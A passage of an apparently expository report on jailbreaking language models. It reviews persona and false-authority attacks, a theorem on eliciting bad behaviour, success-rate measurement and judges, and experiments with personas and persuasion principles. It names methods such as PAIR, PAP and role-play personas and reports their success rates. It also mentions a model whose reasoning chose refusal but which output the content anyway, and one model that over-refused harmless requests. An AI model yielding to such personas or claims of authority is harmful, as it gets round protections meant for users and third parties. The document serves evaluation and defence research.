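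But their paper deliberately focuses on the base model, so by itself it can't show how firmly refusal training fixes the assistant's character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to post-training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the Assistant as a default among the many personas a model can represent. Refusing harmful requests would then be one of the Assistant's traits.

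The three families can therefore get the recipe in two different ways. A persona prompt replaces the Assistant with someone who lacks the trait. A false claim of ownership keeps the Assistant but gives it a reason to share the recipe, since even a scrupulous assistant would read it to the bakery's owner. Fiction can work either way, because the model may speak as the apprentice in the novel or as an Assistant helping a novelist. Training a model never to leave its default character would therefore do little to stop prompts that claim false authority.

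Much of the evidence that Marks and colleagues collect comes from fine-tuning. A model trained to insert security flaws into code may also begin to say it wants to harm people. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code, because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of a malicious character. Jailbreaks don't retrain a model, but these experiments support the idea that context changes what behaviour implies about the speaker. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) links fine-tuning and jailbreaks more closely, reporting that a model conditioned to have an "Evil" character gave harmful answers when a prompt's framing matched that character.

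Computed suffixes are hard for this account to explain, since no familiar character talks in word fragments. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings exploit something like a software bug. The string forces a cooperative opening, and the model then continues as a character who has already agreed. If so, a suffix and a persona prompt can produce the same answer in quite different ways. The three researchers say they are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains models' behavior.

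*Blind Compliance* (2026) attributes more of the problem to post-training. It argues that training on human preferences makes models specifically vulnerable to persona jailbreaks, in which the user gains control over the model through a sustained relationship. It also says that efforts to make models resist personas have had minimal success, which is hard to reconcile with Claude v1.3's resistance to the best-known personas in 2023.

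### A model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn the idea of several characters in one model into a theorem. They first assume that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then write the probability that the model gives to any text as a mixture of two components:

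$$P = a\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-a)\,P_{\text{good}}$$

Here $P_{\text{bad}}$ produces badly behaved text, $P_{\text{good}}$ produces well-behaved text, and $a$ is the weight of $P_{\text{bad}}$ before any prompt. Safety training can make $a$ very small.

A prompt $s$ changes the weights. If $a_s$ is the weight of the bad component after the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{a_s}{1-a_s} = \log\frac{a}{1-a} + \log\frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s)}{P_{\text{good}}(s)}$$

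Any text that is likelier under the bad component therefore moves the model towards bad behaviour, even if the text asks for nothing.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. The bad component must stay bad after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$. It must also be distinguishable from the good one. However much text we draw from $P_{\text{bad}}$, the next sentence must on average still favour the bad component by more than a fixed amount $\beta$:

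$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_{\text{bad}}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{bad}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P_{\text{good}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right] > \beta$$

($D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two components give to the next sentence, for sentences drawn from the bad one.)

Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The length they guarantee, in sentences, is

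$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{a} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

In words, if bad behaviour has any probability at all, some prompt brings it out, and that prompt needn't be long.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose $a = 0.001$, so the log-odds of the bad component start at about −6.9. If each sentence about the retired baker is four times as likely under the bad component as under the other, it adds $\log 4$, or about 1.39, to the log-odds. Five such sentences bring the odds to about even.

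| Sentences of context | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 7 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

Most of the change happens over a few sentences in the middle, so someone who gave up after three might conclude that the method doesn't work. Making $a$ ten times smaller would require only about 1.7 more sentences. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula guarantees success with eight sentences.

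Wolf and colleagues also prove versions of this result for more realistic settings. A system message that encourages good behaviour raises the guaranteed length by an amount proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the context and count in favour of the good component, so the user has to write more in total than they would in a single message. If the developer samples $n$ answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length grows by only $\log n / \beta$.

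To see whether a real model behaves like this, they tested Llama 2 13B chat, Meta's open-weight model. Nobody can extract a bad component from a finished model, so they trained a copy to behave disagreeably as a substitute. They then fed the original model increasingly long passages written by the copy. Their fitted values implied that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behaviour, which was close to what they saw. A default system message delayed the change by roughly one sentence. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the base model than in the chat model. They conjecture that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, so each sentence of context has a larger effect. The experiments tested general traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not whether the model would answer a dangerous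 technical question.

### What the theorem leaves out

The most basic objection is that a real model may not be a fixed mixture. Wolf and colleagues point out that $P$ can always be written as a sum of two parts, so the theorem's conclusion depends on its other assumptions. One strong assumption is that the bad component stays bad after every prompt. A model playing a retired baker who gives away recipes may still refuse to help with a burglary, in which case one persona would not unlock every kind of request.

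There is evidence both for and against the idea that models update like a mixture. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contain many examples of a behaviour, and fitted a formula derived from the same Bayesian reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back, as we'd expect if training had reduced $a$ and left the bad component intact. Across seven instruction-tuned models, though, formulas with no Bayesian assumptions fitted about equally well, so they don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reject that hypothesis. A Bayesian learner's forecasts shouldn't drift, on average, when it adds its own simulated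 observations to the data, but they found language models whose forecasts did.

Training can also change how a model weighs context, and not only the starting weight $a$. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on small models that they trained from scratch, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs altered what the models knew about each source of text, while ordinary fine-tuning mostly changed the starting weights. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) makes this kind of change an explicit goal. For a harmful request $q$ and any persona $p$, the probability of a safe answer should not depend on the persona:

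$$\Pr(\text{safe}\mid p, q) = \Pr(\text{safe}\mid q)$$

In the illustration, suppose training reduced the weight of each sentence about the baker from a factor of 4 to 1.1. Reaching even odds would then take about 72 sentences instead of five, and with a factor of 1, no number of them would be enough, though other text might still work. Claude v1.3 came close to this goal for a few well-known personas, but it went too far and refused harmless requests too. The equation doesn't rule this out because it covers only harmful requests.

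The theorem covers only the model, not safeguard classifiers. The nearest case that Wolf and colleagues analyse is choosing the best of $n$ answers, but the user always sees an answer under that rule, whereas a classifier can withhold every answer.

Finally, proving that a prompt exists doesn't make it easy to find. Wolf and colleagues construct theirs by sampling from the bad component, which an attacker can't access, and their experiment needed a specially trained copy of an open-weight model. People who write personas use their own sense of how a rule-breaking character talks as a rough substitute. The success of amateurs shows that this can be good enough, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often.

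### What each account implies about transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer another explanation, based on how jailbreaks transfer between models. They argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text internally, not merely gaps in safety training. If so, two models that represent ordinary text in similar ways should share the same flaws. Angell et al. acknowledge that the specific mechanism is unknown.

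None of the 2023 papers set out to predict transfer, but each account has consequences for it:

| Account | From one developer's model to another's | From a model to its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | General methods transfer widely, because every developer trains for both obedience and refusal | Methods keep working unless the balance of training changes |
| Mismatched generalisation | Prompts transfer where both sets of refusal examples have the same gap | Known templates fail after targeted training, while unfamiliar framings still work |
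| Role-play | Characters common in the training data transfer better than computed strings | Personas weaken if post-training fixes the Assistant's character more firmly, but false authority may not |
| Mixture theorem | Prompts that succeed by a wide margin transfer, and borderline ones don't | A smaller $a$ calls for somewhat longer prompts |
| Shared representations | Transfer rises with the similarity of the two models | Successors that represent text in much the same way inherit the weakness |

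The prediction about margins follows from the invented numbers above. Suppose a second model has $a = 0.00001$ and weighs each sentence the same way. The five-sentence prompt that reached even odds on the first model gives the bad component a weight of only 1% on the second, while a ten-sentence prompt gives it 91%. Both prompts might look successful if tested only on the first model.

Model updates should help show whether a persona jailbreak works because of competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. If a developer trains against one persona and unrelated personas also stop working, the training has changed how the model weighs instructions, which points to competing objectives. If only close copies of that persona stop working, the training has just covered inputs that earlier training missed.

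The effect of shared representations on transfer is harder to isolate, because models with similar representations often come from the same developer and have similar refusal training. If jailbreaks transfer more often between such models, either similarity could be the cause. A better test is to make one model more like another by training it only on the other's answers to harmless requests, and then see whether jailbreaks transfer between them more often.

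## How success is scored, and why published rates disagree

Testing these predictions about transfer means comparing success rates between models, and often between papers. Two rates are comparable only if the researchers chose similar harmful requests, numbers of attempts per request, and sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The rates also depend on the judge that scores each response and, if the scores run along a scale, on the threshold above which a response counts as a success.

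### Choosing the requests

Poorly chosen requests can make a jailbreak test unreliable. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found several kinds of bad request in earlier datasets. In AdvBench, a popular dataset, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so this one topic has a disproportionate effect on a model's score. Other requests can't be answered, such as one that asks whether certain symptoms mean cancer but never lists them. Still others aren't really forbidden, such as a question about cannabis edibles that another dataset treats as malicious but GPT-4 readily answered.

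Souly and colleagues compiled 313 replacement questions in six categories, including non-violent crime, disinformation and violence, and checked that current models from the major developers refused all of them. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so responses are easy to check and publishing the questions does little harm. The set therefore leaves out questions that need rare expertise, where a jailbreak could do the most damage.

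### Scoring vague answers

Suppose a persona prompt gets the bakery's model to reply, as the retired baker, that the ginger cake is a family treasure made with flour, patience and plenty of ginger. The model hasn't refused, but nobody could bake the cake from its reply. The simplest judges count any response without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, so they would count this one.

The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that reads the original request and the response. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

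$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

If the baker's reply gets 2 for being specific (0.25 after rescaling) and 4 for being convincing (0.75), it scores 0.5. Whether that counts as a success depends on the threshold. Angell and colleagues, who used the same judge, counted scores of 0.5 or more as successes, so the reply would just pass. The rubric's wording can also raise scores. In the version reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge unsure between two ratings must give the higher one.

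To see how well automated judges match people, Souly and colleagues had five people rate responses from four models to 17 jailbreaks. They compared the median rating for each of 1,361 responses with the scores from StrongREJECT and seven other judges. The table shows some of the results. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human raters' ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

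| Judge | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the response is a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases inflated the scores and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so a researcher using it to compare personas with ciphers could easily conclude that the less effective one worked better. HarmBench, a benchmark with its own trained classifier, did almost as well as StrongREJECT.

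Souly and colleagues then ran 37 jailbreaks on all 313 requests. Most scored well below the rates in the papers that introduced them, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. For example, Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

The most effective methods, PAIR and PAP, both use a language model to write the jailbreak rather than relying on handwritten templates. PAIR keeps revising a prompt until it works, while PAP uses persuasion techniques such as logical appeals. Both produce readable prose, so plain-language attacks were among the few that remained effective under stricter scoring.

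Some weak answers may come from a model that is still partly refusing. To rule this out, the researchers applied the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same pattern appeared when the researchers wrapped 171 harmless exam questions in the jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. The damage was especially noticeable with unusual encodings, so a persona written in ordinary English may do less harm to the answer.

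### The jailbreak tax

A StrongREJECT score doesn't show that an answer is correct. If the retired baker confidently gives a full recipe with ten times too much baking soda, a judge who can't bake may give it full marks. Checking answers to dangerous questions takes expertise, and there is often no unrestricted version of the model to show how good the answer could have been.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They used 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, all with known answers. In some experiments a system message told the model to refuse the subject, and in others the researchers trained it to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about dangerous subjects, which set off the refusals that the model already had. They then applied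 eight jailbreaks and measured how much accuracy the model lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The jailbreak tax, which is the loss of accuracy after a jailbreak, is calculated only from questions that the model didn't refuse. It therefore doesn't measure how often the jailbreak works, and a jailbreak that rarely works can have no tax.

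On the maths problems, PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and the related method TAP got past refusals more than 99% of the time, but the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. Across the eight methods, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between a method's success rate and how much it reduced accuracy.

Telling the model in its system message to answer after all restored its full accuracy, so the refusal training itself hadn't caused the loss. Filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions also reduced accuracy very little. PAIR and TAP, by contrast, rewrite the prompt and can drop a detail that a maths problem depends on. The researchers also tested a variant of PAIR with instructions to leave the question itself unchanged. Changes to the question may explain how PAIR can look so strong in one study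 and reduce accuracy so much in the other. A slightly altered question can still get a specific and convincing answer, but in maths the answer will be wrong.

None of the eight methods just wrapped a handwritten persona around an unchanged question, so these figures don't measure the jailbreak tax for DAN or similar prompts. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also objects that maths and biology questions may not represent what malicious users ask for.

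The tax may be disappearing in newer models. Nikolić and colleagues found it about as high in Llama 3.1 405B as in much smaller versions. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, found that the tax shrank as models became more capable. Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little accuracy under nearly all of the jailbreaks when it had the most time to reason. The study's fixed templates may also have helped to preserve the questions. Accuracy still fell on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and preliminary tests of multi-step work with tools showed substantial losses. The study used harmless biology questions and measured accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak got past the safeguards. It concludes that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful to an attacker.

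### How JailMeter checks for an answer

Huang and colleagues' judge, JailMeter, addresses a different weakness. They argue that jailbreaks fill responses with irrelevant material, such as a character's chatter or the steps of a puzzle, and that this misleads the judge. JailMeter therefore extracts the relevant parts before making a decision. One model call splits the response into chunks, and another selects those that bear on the original request. Two more calls rate the selection for relevance ($s_{\text{rel}}$) and conciseness ($s_{\text{con}}$), and their comments guide the next selection. This continues until a combined score stops improving or the process reaches a limit on the number of rounds:

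$$\text{quality} = s_{\text{rel}} - \beta\,(1-s_{\text{con}})$$

Here $\beta$ sets the penalty for leaving in padding, and Huang and colleagues recommend 0.5. A final call receives only the request and the selected evidence, and counts a success if the evidence matches what the user wanted and answers the request completely. For the retired baker's first reply, the evidence would be only flour and ginger, so the attempt would fail. The recipe with too much baking soda would probably pass, because the test does not check accuracy.

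To compare judges, the researchers ran 11 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o mini, threw out the obvious refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand. Three people who labelled a sample of 100 agreed closely. The table shows how JailMeter and four earlier judges did on the 330 responses. The first column of figures is calculated from the published precision and recall. PastTense is the judge from a paper on rewording requests into the past tense, and JailbreakRadar comes from a benchmark of attacks.

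| Judge | Responses counted as successes | Real successes found (recall) | Counted successes that were real (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 99% | 24% |
| PastTense | 42% | 75% | 40% |
| HarmBench (prompted model) | 34% | 81% | 53% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 95% | 93% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 26% | 69% |

About 22% of the responses were successes according to the human labels. The same responses could get a success rate of 8% or 92%, depending on the judge.

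JailMeter had an advantage here because the people labelling the responses used the same definition of success that its designers had built into it. Accuracy can also mislead on these data because most of the responses were failures. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that an earlier study had used as part of its judge, found none of the successes and was still right 78% of the time.

The low figure for StrongREJECT is also in dispute. Huang and colleagues report 80.9% accuracy for it and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 37.5%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports 93.0% and 85.0% on data from the same collection. The results may differ because whoever runs a judge has to choose the model that applies the rubric and the threshold for turning its scores into successes and failures. Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT recognised no successes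 when GPT-5.1 did the scoring. Their own judge did better with GPT-4o mini than with the larger GPT-4o.

In a retest of 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, scored with a smaller, cheaper version of JailMeter, some methods fell far below their original rates. The study attributes this to rewriting that drifts from the original request, so that the model cooperates but answers a different question. Small models sometimes looked safer than large ones only because they couldn't follow a complicated prompt.

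### One attempt or ten

Even with a fixed judge, a prompt can get different scores on different runs. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreaks to the StrongREJECT requests to make 10,329 prompts, then sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. For most prompts, all ten responses got the same score. But for nearly one prompt in five, scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest, and for about a quarter, the lowest and highest scores were at least 0.75 apart. Some of this variation may come from inconsistency in the judge, which was also a language model.

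Angell and colleagues therefore report two numbers. They call the average score over the ten responses the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score its success. These can be far apart. If an attempt works with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, a user who tries ten times has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. One paper could therefore correctly report 10% and another 65% for the same prompt on the same model, if the first scores single attempts and the second counts any success in ten.

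It isn't safe to convert one rate into the other with this formula, however, because requests differ. A 10% average can arise in several ways:

| Chance of success on each request | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every request | 10% | 65% |
| 20% on half of them, none on the rest | 10% | 45% |
| Certain on a tenth of them, none on the rest | 10% | 10% |

If a jailbreak succeeds on 10% of attempts, averaged across prompts, it can be expected to succeed at least once in ten independent attempts on at most 65% of those prompts. The true figure will often be lower, because most of the prompts in Angell and colleagues' data got the same score every time.

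Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed responses as successes, a jailbreak that never works will have a measured success rate of 2% on one attempt and about 18% over ten.

Trying many different jailbreaks raises the score, much as repeating one does. In Souly and colleagues' test on GPT-4o, the best single method averaged 0.74. Picking the most effective of the 37 methods for each request raised the average to 0.95.

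### The text before the jailbreak

Most tests send a jailbreak to a model in its default setup, but many real applications begin with a system message. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept each jailbreak and model the same and changed only that message. They used five personality descriptions, one for each of psychology's "Big Five" traits, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness. None was meant to affect safety, and without a jailbreak the models refused every harmful request under all five.

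The model's assigned personality could greatly change how often a jailbreak succeeded. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of requests by default and 58% with the conscientious personality. A different attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% with another personality. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so random word choice doesn't explain these changes.

No personality was consistently safer. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate by 56 points, another's by four and a third's not at all. Ordinary job descriptions also changed the success rate. In a test where the default rate was 14%, asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 points, while asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by ten.

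In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. That count makes the effect look stronger than it is, because it uses the highest of five results, and with 50 requests a single extra success adds two percentage points. For example, under the attack that did so well on Llama 2 7B, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 92% to at most 96%. The largest shifts are too big to explain this way, but they come from small open-weight models and automated attacks, not from personas that people wrote by hand.

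A default test can also miss a difference between models. With no personality assigned, the same attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 90% to Llama 3.1 8B. Across the five personalities, the rate never fell below 72% for Llama 3 8B but dropped as low as 38% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Before comparing two rates

A reader comparing rates from two papers should look for the following details:

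- How often the model answered the same requests with no jailbreak.
- The number of requests. In the worst case, the 90% margin of error on an average is about 5 percentage points with 313 requests, 12 with 50 and 14 with 32.
- Whether the rate is an average over attempts or counts the best one, and whether the researchers picked the best of several templates.
- The judge, the model that ran it and the threshold. It also matters whether refusals were still in the total, since removing them raises the rate.
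- The system message, the sampling settings and any limit on the length of the response, which can cut off an answer before it becomes useful.
- The exact version of the model, and whether safeguard classifiers were running.

Papers often leave out some of these choices. When they do, it is safer to compare results within each paper, such as how much a persona raises the success rate over the direct request, because the same choices usually apply to both. This doesn't correct for a poor judge, though. A search for refusal phrases will favour whichever jailbreak produces the fewest refusals, even if the responses never contain the harmful instructions requested.

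## Experiments on personas and reassigned roles

A persona prompt names a character, but it also makes the message longer and often tells the model how to format its reply. Researchers can isolate the character's effect by keeping the harmful request the same and changing only who the model, or the person asking, is supposed to be, though few experiments do this cleanly.

### Personas written for each request

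*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of personas. The researchers listed 43 kinds of content that model providers prohibited, such as disinformation campaigns, and used one request for each. GPT-4 then wrote personas suited to each request, such as a propagandist for the one about disinformation, whereas DAN is a single character used for every question. The researchers collected 1,935 responses under personas from each of three models, and GPT-4 judged whether each contained harmful content of the intended kind.

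| Model | Harmful responses without a persona | Harmful responses with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the abstract and the results table agree with each other.)

The rates without a persona are so low partly because some of the requests sound harmless. In one published example, the user asks about the roles of men and women in society. A model can answer that politely without refusing, but GPT-4 gave a sexist answer when it was playing a character. The persona changed the content of the answer here rather than getting the model past a refusal. The effect was largest in categories where the harm lies in the character's opinions. Across the three models, 96% of responses were harmful in the xenophobia category, 83% in disinformation and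 81% in sexism.

Shah and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand and found that GPT-4, which they used as the judge, had missed about a third of the harmful ones. They therefore treat their rates of harmful responses as lower bounds.

The same prompts worked on all three models, and they worked best on Claude 2. The best computed suffixes from Zou and colleagues had succeeded on only 2.1% of attempts against Claude 2, compared with 46.9% against GPT-4. But the personas' success across models is less surprising than it would be for prompts that a search had tuned to one model, because GPT-4 wrote the personas without trying them out on any target.

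Claude 2's result also suggests that training against personas could be narrow in 2023. Its predecessor, Claude v1.3, had resisted nearly all the famous role-play templates Wei and colleagues tried. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is loose, but we would expect this pattern if Anthropic's refusal training had covered well-known characters and missed new ones.

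Shah and colleagues report that the leading models usually refused to take on a harmful character when simply told to. They estimate that a person needed one to four hours to write a working prompt by hand. Revising drafts written by GPT-4 cut this to 10–30 minutes.

### Fewer refusals, but hardly more harmful answers

Shah and colleagues fitted the character to the request, so their results can't show what a persona does by itself. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used personas unrelated to any particular request. They began with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, then used an automated search to produce new versions and keep those that drew the fewest refusals. The resulting personas read as ordinary prose, but they count as optimised attacks under this report's definitions.

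According to the abstract, the personas cut refusal rates by 50–70% and raised the success rates of other jailbreaks by 10–20% when combined with them. The first figure needs care because the results table covers two different sets of requests. One is AdvBench, which consists of direct requests for harmful content, and the other is a set from the TrustLLM benchmark whose prompts are already jailbreaks.

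| Target and requests | Refused, no persona | Refused, with persona | Harmful answers, no persona | Harmful answers, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |

Refusals almost disappeared, yet on AdvBench the share of harmful answers rose by less than one percentage point. The models mostly gave off-topic answers instead of refusing. A study that measured success by the absence of refusal phrases would have rated the jailbreak as nearly perfect.

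The drops in the table are larger than the headline range of 50–70%, which appears to describe personas moved to models that the search hadn't used. On the TrustLLM prompts, the persona found on GPT-4o mini lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate from 91% to 19% and that of Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 88% to 37%. The persona found on GPT-4o lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate from 84% to 29%. Llama 3.1 8B was much less affected and still refused 75% of the TrustLLM prompts and 88% of the AdvBench requests.

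The second headline figure has better support. Zhang and colleagues added their personas to four other jailbreak methods and tested them on two models with two sets of requests. The share of harmful answers rose in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 27 points, and fell by two points in the other. With PAP, which uses persuasion techniques, it rose from 55% to 71% for GPT-4o on AdvBench. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 49% to 81%, even though the persona alone had almost no effect on that model. A persona can therefore strengthen another jailbreak method even on a model where it fails alone.

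Adding the persona to PAP made GPT-4o give more harmful answers, but its average harmfulness score fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.14. This second measure rated each response from 1 to 5. Some of the additional answers must have been mild, or some of the old ones became less useful. GPT-4o mini did all of this scoring, including for its own answers.

The personas may also have had a weak effect on their own because the search selected them for reducing refusals, not for producing harmful answers. In another run on GPT-4o mini, the researchers selected for harmful answers instead. The best persona from that run doubled the share of harmful answers to the TrustLLM prompts, from 22.5% to 45.1%. Unlike the earlier personas, though, it did not help PAP, which scored 44.1% without it and 43.7% with it.

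### Character, wording and length

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also give some evidence on whether the character itself matters, or only the extra text. All 35 starting personas added a character description to the request, but even with the best of them GPT-4o refused 94% of the AdvBench requests, so an added description wasn't enough to get past that model's refusals. On GPT-4o mini, the best starting persona reduced refusals from 99% to 48%, with no search beyond picking the best of the 35.

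The exact wording also had an effect. Paraphrasing the finished personas with GPT-4o raised refusal rates on AdvBench from about 1% to 30% for GPT-4o mini and 27% for GPT-4o. The paraphrases kept roughly the same character, and most of the personas' effect remained.

The persona's position in the prompt also mattered, as it had for the Evil Confidant persona in Wei and colleagues' tests. The figures above come from personas in the system message, which ordinary users of a chat app can't write. With the best starting persona, GPT-4o mini refused 48% of AdvBench requests when the persona was in the system message, 63% when it was at the start of the user's message and 85% when it was at the end.

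*Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates character from wording more directly. An independent tester put 30 of the StrongREJECT requests to six models from the French company Mistral, released between December 2025 and May 2026, then repeated the requests inside a short persona instruction. Only the character's name changed in the instruction, and the characters came from well-known fiction or history. The tester did not search for effective wording.

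Without a persona, the newest models, Mistral Small from March 2026 and Mistral Medium 3.5 from May, refused 93–97% of the requests, about as often as open-weight models from other developers. Their average StrongREJECT scores were 0.03 to 0.04. The older, smaller Ministral 8B refused 77% and scored 0.17. With a persona, every Mistral model scored between 0.45 and 0.51.

Personas had little effect on the five comparison models. Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 4.1 8B, Gemma 4 26B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B averaged about 0.04 with personas, and the highest score for any group of characters was 0.17, for Qwen3 8B playing cartoon villains. Llama, Gemma and Qwen accepted both villainous and virtuous parts but mostly refused the harmful request. A developer evidently doesn't have to forbid role play to stop simple personas from working as jailbreaks.

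Since the instruction's wording and length stayed the same, differences in score between characters must come from the characters themselves. Villains raised the scores most, morally grey characters less and heroes least. This order fits the idea that a persona prompt replaces the usual assistant with someone who has fewer scruples. But heroes such as Gandalf and Hermione Granger, who aren't known for lacking scruples, still raised most models' scores somewhat, so something besides the character's morals must contribute. It could be the effect of being told to answer as someone else. One could test this by keeping the instruction but naming the ordinary assistant as the character.

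The study is small, and its author calls it observational. With 30 requests, the difference between refusing 93% and 97% is a single request. The comparison models were mostly smaller than Mistral's largest, and the author didn't test the leading models from other companies. But the gap between about 0.04 and nearly 0.5 is far too wide for sample size alone to explain, and it appeared in all six Mistral models.

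Mistral's newest releases are better at refusing plain requests but remain as vulnerable to personas as before. We would expect this from mismatched generalisation, one of the explanations for jailbreaks given earlier, if the additional refusal training consisted mainly of plainly worded requests. Mistral hasn't confirmed that it did.

According to the post, personas similar to those that worked on the bare models also worked in Mistral's own chat product, sometimes after one or two changes to the prompt. The product's reasoning mode was harder to jailbreak, but personas still worked there. In one case, the model's written reasoning ended with the conclusion that it had to refuse while staying in character, but its reply included the requested content anyway.

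### Changing who is asking

In the bakery example, a customer who claims to be the owner changes their own role, not the model's. A group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania has run the largest experiments on such changes. It includes Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his seven principles of persuasion. Two of these principles concern who is speaking. "Authority" is the tendency to defer to experts and officials, and "unity" is the tendency to favour people who share one's identity, such as family.

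*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, tested persuasion principles in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance, with and without each principle. Overall, compliance rose from 33% without the principles to 72% with them. For the insult request, it rose from 32% to 72% when the user said that a famous AI developer, rather than an unknown person, had assured them the model would help.

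Some comparisons in this study were not tightly controlled. For example, the version of the insult request that appealed to family feeling had two more sentences than its control, so the extra warmth and length could have contributed to the rise from 2% to 47%. An insult is also a trivial harm, and GPT-4o mini was a small model without a reasoning step.

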